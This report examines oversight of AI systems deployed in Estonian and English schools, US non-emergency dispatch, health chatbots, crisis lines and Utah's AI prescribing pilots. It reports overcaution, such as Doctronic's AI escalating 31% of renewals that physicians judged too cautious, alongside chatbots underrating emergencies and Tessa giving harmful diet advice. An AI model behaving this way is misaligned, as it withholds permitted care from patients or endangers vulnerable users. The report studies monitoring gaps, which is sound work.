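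Pupils complained most often that ITI asks questions when they want an answer. ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential* reports that pupils in a survey called it "really annoying" but said it had potential. A company that judged the app by use and ratings might make it give answers more readily, which would turn it into something like GPT Base. Jaan Aru of the University of Tartu, who leads the study of the programme's impact, has warned that pupils may not prefer the tool that teaches them better. Low use is also a problem. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* describes pupils who switch to other AI apps that answer at once, and neither the school nor the programme can see what they do there.

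Many of them had such habits before the programme began. A study in early 2024 found that 90% of Estonian upper-secondary pupils had used AI for studying, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the country's teachers' newspaper, Õpetajate Leht. For these pupils, the alternative to ITI may be an ordinary chatbot, so an impact study that compared ITI only with books would miss any benefit from drawing them away from ordinary chatbots.

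Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026) describes discussions that AI Leap held with 950 upper-secondary pupils at 18 schools from March to May 2026. The programme also publishes an independent analysis of its risks by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. These efforts can reveal problems that pupils and teachers notice, but the pupils in Turkey who used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less. Only tests without the app could show a similar loss in Estonia.

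Estonia expanded its programme before it had such results. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that the programme would expand to vocational schools from September 2026, after only one school year. The risk is smaller than in El Salvador, because fewer pupils are involved and the app gives hints rather than answers. In November 2026, Visak still expected research to lead to changes in the app.

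### What England asks suppliers to monitor

In England, the Department for Education sets standards for companies that sell AI products to schools and colleges. It published its guidance, *Generative AI* (2025), in January 2025 and expanded it a year later. The department expects products for pupils to record what pupils type and what the system replies, analyse performance metrics, and alert a supervisor at the school when a pupil reaches or tries to reach harmful content.

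These measures should work best for dangers that a filter can recognise, such as a pupil asking about ways to self-harm. When a pupil asks for the answer to ¾ + ⅙, the exchange contains nothing harmful, so it sets off no alert, though the record would still let a supplier count such requests. The usefulness of the performance metrics depends on which ones a supplier chooses. Practice scores would qualify, but they rose by 48% with the tool that made Turkish pupils learn less.

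The Department for Education has at least recognised the risk. The January 2026 update to its safety standards for generative AI products added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, a summary by the law firm Stone King, explains that the section on cognitive development responds to "cognitive offload", in which pupils leave the thinking to the AI. In the department's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the education secretary promised that the standards would prevent AI from substituting for cognitive development.

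Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools already in schools don't yet meet the new requirements. It is also unclear what meeting them would involve. According to AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*, the Department for Education and the University of Oxford have been asking for examples that illustrate the standards through imagined products and conversations. Such examples can help a developer write a tutor that gives hints before answers, but they can't show whether pupils learn more from it. To find that out, schools would have to test pupils without the tutor. England plans to make AI tutors available nationally from 2027.

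## Emergency calls, urgent triage and crisis lines

A caller whose father has stopped breathing needs help within minutes, so a supervisor who reviews the call the next day can protect only other callers. Late review does less harm in teaching, because a pupil who learns too little from an AI tutor can usually catch up.

Such calls are also rare. Even on Copenhagen's emergency number, only 0.7% of the calls analysed in a trial concerned a cardiac arrest. A supervisor who picks calls at random from a non-emergency line will mostly hear about noise and parked cars. The dispatch centre often doesn't know what happened after a call, because the hospital or the police have that information. If the centre sent nobody, its records may show only a closed complaint.

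### A call about a barking dog

Dispatchers on a non-emergency line also judge how callers are feeling. The newsletter Frontline Intelligence gives the example of someone who rings at 2:45 a.m. about a barking dog but is really frightened and doesn't know which number to call.

Suppose an AI worker answers that call. A woman whispers that the neighbour's dog has been barking for an hour and that it never barks like this. The speech software has to pick out her words over the noise, and then the AI worker has to classify the call. "Noise complaint" fits everything she has said, so the AI worker asks for the address, files the complaint and ends the call. A human dispatcher might have asked why she was whispering and learned that she had heard someone in her garden.

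If the woman had mentioned the intruder, the AI worker would probably have transferred her. According to *Aurelian*, a page by Y Combinator, which invested in the company that makes Ava, the system transfers emergencies to the 911 line and sends the dispatcher the caller's location and key statements. But it has to detect the emergency first, and she gave it very little sign of one.

If the intruder breaks in, she may dial 911 and reach a human, who opens a new incident. The police report begins with the break-in, and nobody has a reason to look for an earlier complaint about a dog. The centre could look for such cases automatically by listing every phone number or address that appears in a closed AI call and again in a 911 call within a day. It already has both sets of records, so it wouldn't need anything from a hospital. The search would still miss people who never called again.

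### How many dispatch centres use AI call-takers

Nobody publishes a count of the US dispatch centres where AI answers callers, and the suppliers' figures mostly measure something else. Axon, a police technology company, said in a press release about its purchase of Prepared that Prepared's software supported more than 1,000 agencies in 49 states. That figure covers the whole product, including translation and video for human call-takers. TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers* gave an early count of over a dozen US cities for Aurelian. The total for 2026 may be from a few dozen to a few hundred of the more than 5,000 centres that answer 911 calls.

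Public records confirm only a few of them. Fairfax County (2025), in Virginia, announced a test on its non-emergency line in August 2025. Benton County Emergency Services planned to start on 13 January 2026. Public records can also contain figures that the agency hasn't checked. Before its own system had taken a call, Benton County told residents that similar agencies handled about 74% of non-emergency calls through automation.

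The most detailed figures come from Motorola Solutions, which supplies the San Diego County sheriff. The company reports that it deployed its AI call agent in five weeks, compared with two years for the previous system. The agent has run 24 hours a day since February 2026. The line gets 250,000 calls a year, and Motorola puts the "deflection rate" at 71%, which would mean that about 490 calls a day don't reach a dispatcher. Many of these may be easy to handle, since callers often wanted another city's police and used to wait 20 minutes to find out.

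Y Combinator claims that Aurelian has automated hundreds of thousands of calls and sent over 10,000 urgent ones to 911. If the total is between 200,000 and 900,000, the system treated between 1% and 5% of calls as urgent. Many of the urgent callers would otherwise have been on hold, so the AI worker may well have got help to them sooner. But the 10,000 figure includes only the emergencies that the system recognised. If it missed one for every hundred it caught, it missed about 100.

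People who dial 911 may also benefit. The trade site Police1 cites an informal survey by Prepared in which only around 6% of centres had staff dedicated to non-emergency calls. At the other centres, a dispatcher writing down a noise complaint can't answer the next emergency call.

### How supervisors review the calls

APCO and NENA, the two main US associations for dispatch professionals, published a joint standard in 2015 that recommends reviewing at least 2% of calls at random. They wrote it for human call-takers, whose habits a supervisor can learn from a small sample. In San Diego, 2% of the deflected calls would be about 3,550 a year. If the AI agent missed one emergency in every 10,000 deflected calls, it would miss about 18 a year, and supervisors would have only a 30% chance of reviewing any of them.

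Prepared advertises software that evaluates every call in real time. Evaluating every call removes the sampling problem, but the software still has to detect the failure. An automated rater could give the call about the barking dog full marks if it checked the call against the script for noise complaints.

Benton County has promised that the leaders of its dispatch centre will oversee performance and outcomes. To know the outcomes, they would have to find out what happened to callers after the AI worker closed the case, for example by ringing some of them back.

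The US seems to have no standard yet for how many emergencies an AI call-taker may miss, or for how a centre should test one before launch. CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency, has published an infographic on AI in emergency centres, but it only describes uses of the technology. There also seems to be no public case of a caller who came to harm because an AI call-taker missed an emergency, though few people would be in a position to notice one.

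### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the best trial of AI on emergency calls. The system listened to calls to Copenhagen's emergency number from September 2018 to December 2019 but did not take part in them. Every second, it used the words spoken so far to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. If this passed a threshold, the system could alert the dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic who was free to ignore the alert.

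When the system suspected a cardiac arrest, random assignment determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the patient really was in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). In both groups they took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest.

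The alert may still have a small benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised more than 90% of these arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible.

The system found more of the cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did across all 169,049 calls it processed, but it raised many more false alarms.

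| | Dispatchers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly identified as not cardiac arrest | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The dispatchers' 77.5% is lower than either figure in the main analysis because that analysis included only arrests the system had recognised, which were probably easier to recognise.

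More than four in five alerts were false, which may be why dispatchers sometimes ignored correct ones. Ignoring correct alerts is the opposite of automation bias, and a monitoring system with many false alarms can cause it too. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the tool didn't explain its alerts, so dispatchers couldn't tell correct ones from false ones. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but 1,519 more ambulances would have gone out on a full emergency response, or about 28 for each extra arrest. A city might reasonably accept that ratio for cardiac arrests, but not for every complaint that could turn out to be serious.

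The researchers matched the calls with Denmark's national cardiac arrest registry, so they could count the arrests that dispatchers and the software had missed. Dispatchers missed about 250 of 1,110, and the software missed about 165. A centre that couldn't match its calls with a registry would have known about few of these. The software also failed to process a quarter of all calls in the trial because of downtime.

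In 2023 Jonathan Wenstrup and colleagues reported that a similar model recognised 63% of strokes in calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline, compared with 53% for the call-takers. They ran it on recordings, so they couldn't learn whether call-takers would have acted on its alerts. Suppliers now sell related tools to US centres. CISA describes software that transcribes calls, picks out keywords and sends a written alert, and suggests that this may reduce response times. The alerts tested earlier in Copenhagen did not reduce response times, so a centre that buys such a tool should compare calls with and without it.

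When an AI worker answers the phone itself, there is no dispatcher to ignore its warnings, but also none to recognise the emergencies it misses.

### ChatGPT Health and urgent cases

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the health section of its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Less than seven weeks later, researchers at the New York hospital group Mount Sinai published the first independent test of its advice on urgent cases. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers presented every case in 16 versions, for example with the patient's race changed or someone playing down the symptoms, which gave 960 answers. Each time, the chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or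 going to the emergency department immediately.

ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still recommended waiting. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports, however, that it correctly directed patients with a stroke, meningitis or a severe allergic reaction to the emergency department. For 64% of the patients who only needed to rest at home, it recommended more care than they needed, such as a doctor's appointment.

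The 51.6% comes from very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that going to the emergency department was the only acceptable answer in four of the 60 cases. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each of the four had 16 versions, and 33 of the resulting 64 answers understated the urgency. These were 28 of the 32 answers on asthma and 5 of the 32 on ketoacidosis. The strokes and allergic reactions that the chatbot handled well don't count towards the percentage.

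The asthma cases are also open to dispute. A physician who reviewed them for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the emergency department was the only defensible recommendation for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

Another objection is that the test required the chatbot to answer with a single letter and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed the format and gave the basic version of the same four cases to six other language models.

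| Format | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer in free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style, answer as a letter | 21% |

When the models answered freely, they often advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The graders had to fit this advice into one of the four categories, and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". The share of missed emergencies therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask and score the question. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that its advice is safe.

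OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower gave a similar reply, telling Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The Mount Sinai researchers had argued in their paper that a chatbot that underrates emergencies when given clear information is unlikely to do better when patients leave things out.

Some evidence supports the researchers' side. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, describes an Oxford study in which people talked to chatbots about invented medical problems, and only 43% of them then chose the right next step. One person wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to the emergency department. Another described the same life-threatening condition differently, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home. OpenAI objected that the study had used an older model.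 A chatbot can ask for missing details during a conversation, but it has to identify which details it needs.

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's free default model had improved and now performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In July, five months after the Mount Sinai study, it began offering the health feature to US users. The Mount Sinai team plans to test newer versions, which would show whether the improvement also appears in an outside test.

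In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, considers performance with real patients the decisive test. OpenAI may now be able to carry out part of such a test, because users can connect their medical records to ChatGPT, according to the company's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). With their permission, OpenAI could check how many of the people ChatGPT had advised to wait went to an emergency department within a few days. People who connect their records may differ from other users, but this would still be much better evidence than 64 answers to four written cases.

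### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

A service for vulnerable people can also become unsafe after good test results. From 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that led users through a course to prevent eating disorders. Researchers had written its replies in advance. In a randomised trial with 700 women, those who used Tessa became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

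In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, announced that it would close its human helpline. On 29 May, shortly before the closure, the activist Sharon Maxwell posted on Instagram that NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, had given her advice on losing weight, including cutting calories. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A NEDA official first called the claim a lie, but the charity took Tessa offline the next day, after seeing screenshots.

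The fault came from an update. That June, the US public radio network NPR reported that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI during a 2022 system upgrade. Tessa could then produce replies that no researcher had written, so the trial was no longer good evidence of how it would behave. NEDA's chief executive told NPR that the charity had not known about or approved the change, while the head of Cass said the contract covered it.

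NEDA withdrew Tessa within about a day of Maxwell's post, but the fault had probably existed for months. NPR found that the head of another eating-disorder organisation had received questionable advice about "healthy" snacks from the chatbot in October 2022. NEDA said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa by the time it was withdrawn, and that the organisation had not seen such replies before. Nobody knows how many users received diet advice or whether it harmed them.

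User complaints were unlikely to reveal this fault quickly, because someone with an eating disorder may welcome advice on losing weight. Testing every update with a question about how to lose weight might have revealed the fault before any user saw it.

### AI on crisis lines

Established crisis lines have mostly used AI for supporting tasks and left the conversations to people. Crisis Text Line, a US charity, has used software to rank waiting texters by risk so that volunteers answer the most urgent first. The Trevor Project, which supports young LGBTQ people, has trained its counsellors with simulated callers. If the software's ranking is wrong, someone in danger may wait too long, but a person still eventually reads the message.

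Many people in crisis write to a general chatbot instead. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company designed ChatGPT Health to show a banner for 988, the US suicide and crisis line, in high-risk situations. In the Mount Sinai test, the banner appeared in only four of 14 cases that involved suicidal thoughts. It appeared less reliably when the person described a specific plan, which usually signals more immediate danger, than when the risk was lower.

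Chatbots did better in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, some of whom work for Microsoft, gave each of 15 models 112 invented psychiatric cases. The models rated 23 of 415 emergencies as not urgent enough (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), but in all 23 they still recommended care within 48 hours. Of all the wrong ratings, 97% were too urgent. A crisis line that acted on such ratings would send emergency help to many people who needed only an appointment, and some of them might not contact it again.

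The test was also easier than a real crisis. Each message contained every relevant fact and was typically more than 500 words long, while someone in crisis may write a single sentence. The models underrated 23 emergencies and were highly confident every time, so a rule that hands a conversation to a person when the AI worker is unsure would have caught none of them.

Software can detect a crisis without alerting a human. In a 2025 lawsuit, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued in court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims could be true, because urging someone to seek help does not alert anyone else. A chatbot that displays the number for 988, the US crisis line, leaves the person to make the call,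 whereas a dispatch system can transfer a caller to a human.

From July 2027, a California law will require companies with companion chatbots, which are designed to build a relationship with the user, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that a chatbot recognises most people in danger, or that it shows a crisis number to anyone who mentions feeling sad.

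## Staged release: Utah's trials of AI prescribing

In a staged release, a service starts an AI worker with a small group of people and expands its use only after each stage has met stated conditions. This limits how many people an undiscovered fault can reach. Utah has used staged releases since the winter of 2025–26 to test AI workers that renew prescriptions, and since October 2026 to test one that writes new prescriptions.

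A complete staged release has a narrow task, a first group of patients for whom a person reviews every decision, conditions for moving to the next stage, and a rule for stopping. The conditions and the stopping rule need to be written down before the first patient arrives. Otherwise the company and the regulator have to decide what counts as good enough after they have seen the results, when both may want to continue.

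Staged release is modeled on drug trials. A new drug usually goes to a few dozen volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, and then to several hundred or several thousand, some of whom get a placebo or an existing treatment for comparison. Utah's trials also increase the number of patients step by step, but they reduce supervision as they do. An AI company can also change its model between steps, whereas a drug company sells the same formula that it tested.

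### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic is a US company with a free chatbot that answers health questions. In Utah, its AI worker renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. The fee is $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the trial on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* reports that the trial had begun the month before.

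*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets the rules. Despite its title, all parties signed it in October 2025. Suppose a man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has no refills left. He proves his identity online and uploads a photo of his pill bottle. The system looks up his latest prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database, and passes him to a doctor if the dose has changed. Otherwise the AI worker asks how well the drug is working and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses, allergies or recent laboratory tests. It also checks his other medicines for interactions. If nothing raises a concern, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

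The task is narrow, but the list of drugs isn't. It has 192 entries, from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants and blood thinners.

### The steps in the agreement

Published accounts of the steps differ. According to Dinsmore, a physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

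The agreement limits phase one to 250 patients in total, and a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal for them before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI worker issues renewals for the next 1,000 patients by itself, and physicians review every renewal afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. In Dinsmore's version, physicians would review 250 renewals in each of the nine drug classes, or 2,250 in all. Under the agreement, the first 250 patients are spread over 192 drugs, so physicians will see about 1.3 patients per drug on average, and probably none for some drugs.

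The agreement lists what to measure in each phase but sets no thresholds for moving to the next. The phase one measures are the share of requests the AI worker approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The state can end the trial at any time and for any reason, including a single alarming case, but no result obliges it to do so.

Doctronic has to report complaints and any harm it learns a renewal has caused. Patients can also complain to the state, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician. But the agreement doesn't require the company to follow up with patients, so the state can't estimate what share of harms get reported. The agreement also doesn't limit the number of patients in phase three, when physicians check the smallest share of renewals.

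### The first five months

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the AI worker, none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the state considered harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited anyone, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

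The five-month results followed in May 2026. The AI worker recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI worker escalated the remaining 28%. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

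At these rates, the AI would recommend renewing 720 of every 1,000 prescriptions requested, and physicians would have held back about 65 of those. In phase one, patients don't get these 65 prescriptions until a physician is satisfied, but in phase two all 65 would already be at the pharmacy when the physician read the case. Most of those patients would probably come to no harm, since missing blood test results often turn out to be normal.

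Fierce Healthcare also reports that the first physician or a second one found the decision appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so this review could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician might also have disagreed with some of the 91% that the first had approved.

The physicians worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to move to the next phase. Automation bias could also have raised the agreement rate if they saw the AI worker's recommendation before deciding for themselves. The state has begun an independent review, which would be most informative if its physicians judged each case without knowing the AI worker's decision.

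The sample was also small. If each of the 250 patients in phase one had made one request, the 91% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. In October 2026 the Hungarian news site Origo reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal (Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026)). Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service in about ten months, or the state had not let Doctronic move to the next phase. The original agreement ran for only 12 months, until late October, and could be extended once, by up to a year.

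### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the trial. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and consider whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

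The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the trial. They also said the board should have made its decision in a public meeting.

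The state's answer was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but the board's objection applied mainly to what would follow. Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group, made the same point in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller reply in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. It argues that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board described. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine, which can be worse than a renewal with an imperfect check. But the office concedes that these comparisons are not a complete defence, because a pharmacist talks to the patient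 face to face and missing information matters most in long-term treatment.

The memorandum also accepted some of the doctors' and pharmacists' specific concerns. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also recommended that the AI worker ask about signs of bleeding, recent or planned procedures and newly started painkillers before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and pass the patient to a physician if any answer is yes. Under the recommendations, patients on either blood thinner should also see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The state later dropped two drugs in all, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

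These changes came from experts who read the list, not from the trial's results. Phase one had so few patients per drug that it might never have revealed that flecainide was a poor choice. The clinicians who examined the list before launch removed other risky drugs but left flecainide on it. The same memorandum describes the list as free of drugs that need routine laboratory tests, yet it specifies kidney tests for patients on blood thinners and a blood test for those on chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure. A wider consultation before launch would have been an easy way to find such problems. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

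### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

The next company, a New York start-up called Nolla Health, met the board before launching. On 5 October 2026 it began offering acne treatment through an app that costs about $5 a month. A patient scans her face and answers questions about her health. The AI worker scores the acne from clear to severe, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Unlike Doctronic's system, it starts patients on treatments that no doctor has previously prescribed for them.

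Its task is much narrower in other respects. It can prescribe only eight creams and gels, and only to adults with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that people who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system are among those excluded. Luis Wenus, the company's chief executive, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

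Nolla starts with a group of 100 patients, and a physician checks each of their prescriptions before the pharmacy receives it. The AI worker then prescribes for another 400 people without waiting for approval, and physicians go through those decisions once a week. After that, physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second group at about 500 patients, which may be the total for both groups.

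| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing 192 drugs (before removals) | Prescribing eight acne creams and gels |
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Monthly check after that | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

The supervision is stronger than in Doctronic's first agreement. A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews, and Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Patients also have weekly check-ins, so the company can learn of bad reactions they wouldn't have complained about. But people who stop using the app because a cream burned their skin may also stop answering the check-ins, so the company should count missing answers as well as reports of bad reactions.

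John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, still objects to an AI system practising medicine by itself and doubts it can meet the standards required of doctors. Nolla claims its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

### Other pilots

Utah announced two more agreements on the same day. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI, which will renew prescriptions for stable adults much as Doctronic does and also screen them for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems such as incontinence, and will draft home exercise plans for them. Licensed physical therapists will review the plans at first.

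HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so neither can move to the next stage just because it has reached a certain number of patients. This rule leaves open what results the regulators should require.

### What the first 100 patients can show

Suppose an AI worker like Nolla's may advance to the next stage if it agrees with the physicians in at least 95 of the first 100 cases and no patient has a serious adverse event. If it agrees in exactly 95, its true rate of agreement could be from roughly 89% to 98%. The test doesn't separate good systems from mediocre ones very well. A system with a true rate of 96% would fail about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 92% would pass nearly one time in five.

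A 95% agreement requirement also gives every disagreement the same weight. One case in which the AI worker treated a skin cancer as acne matters more than five in which a physician would have chosen a milder cream. The state should therefore set a separate limit for dangerous errors, which could be zero in a group of this size.

Finding no serious events in 100 patients is also weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If the next 400 patients also had none, the upper limit would fall to 0.6%. For Doctronic, it would be 1.2% after 250 patients with no serious events and 0.24% after 1,250. These limits assume that the company learns of every serious event.

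The 3% ceiling probably overstates the danger for acne creams. Doctors have prescribed these drugs for years and know their side effects, so the trial only has to show whether the AI worker chooses suitable patients. Doctors also know Doctronic's drugs well, but a wrong decision about a blood thinner can kill. A ceiling of 0.24% would still allow 24 serious events in 10,000 patients, and it applies to all the drugs together. If 30 of the 1,250 patients took blood thinners, the ceiling for that group would be about 10%.

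### Failures that full review can miss

Phase one should reveal common mistakes that a physician can recognise from the case record. If the AI worker ignored a reported side effect in one patient in 50, the first 250 patients would almost certainly include an example. If it made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of an example among those 250 would be 22%, rising to 71% by the end of phase two. After that, about 59 such mistakes would have to occur before a check of 5% of cases had a 95% chance of including one.

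Some failures would stay hidden even if physicians reviewed every case forever. Suppose a doctor tells a woman to stop a blood pressure drug because her kidney function has worsened. She misunderstands and asks Doctronic for a renewal. The Surescripts record still shows a valid prescription, she reports no side effects, and the AI worker renews it. The reviewing physician reads the same answers and the same record and agrees, so the renewal counts as a success in the results.

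The May memorandum recognises this gap. A patient's full health record would show the doctor's decision and the kidney tests, and the state considered requiring access to it. But about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and this requirement could exclude many of the people who most need an easier way to renew prescriptions. The memorandum instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline. The state could also measure the gap by obtaining the full records of a random sample of consenting patients and checking whether their renewals were still right.

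Full review also can't show whether patients are better off, because the trial has no comparison group and, according to the memorandum, people who choose the service may differ from those who don't. The state could randomly offer some applicants the AI worker and others a prompt appointment with a clinician, then compare missed doses and hospital visits between the two groups.

The evidence from phase one may also go out of date. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. This would help patients whose renewals the AI worker had escalated unnecessarily, but it could also let through some renewals that it had been right to escalate. The agreement doesn't require an altered system to go back to full review.

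The system's task can also grow. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs to its list, and Oskowitz told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he envisions the system ordering tests and analysing the results. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, calls this "scope creep" and warns that vendors may make large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic needs Utah's written approval to change its plan. The state could make that approval conditional on a new first phase, with full review of every patient who gets one of the added drugs.

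## The argument that deployment outpaces monitoring, premise by premise

Most of Utah's Medical Licensing Board objected to one trial in one state. The same worry about AI workers in general leads to an argument for slower deployment, which has four premises:

1. Contacts grow faster than the checks that can catch failures.
2. Existing checks miss many failures or find them late.
3. The resulting harm is greater than the benefit justifies.
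4. Slower deployment would reduce net harm, meaning the harm that AI workers cause minus the harm that they prevent.

The argument needs all four premises. A hospital manager, for example, could agree that nobody monitors an AI caller properly and still want it to make more calls, because it helps more patients than it hurts.

### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

In December 2026 ECRI, a US non-profit that ranks technology hazards, announced a contract with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals (ECRI, 2026). Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, warned that such devices were arriving "faster than anyone can measure how well they work for real patients". Hospital technology managers share the concern. In *The most dangerous trends in health IT* (Dyrda, 2026), they named AI that outpaces governance as the worst trend in their field.

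Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, blames commercial competition. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet*, he said companies were releasing health chatbots "without enough anchoring in safety and quality and consistency" and that the products needed "much tighter testing". John Whyte of the American Medical Association objects to AI prescribing. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026), he argued that "accuracy claims do not replace clinical judgment" and that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale.

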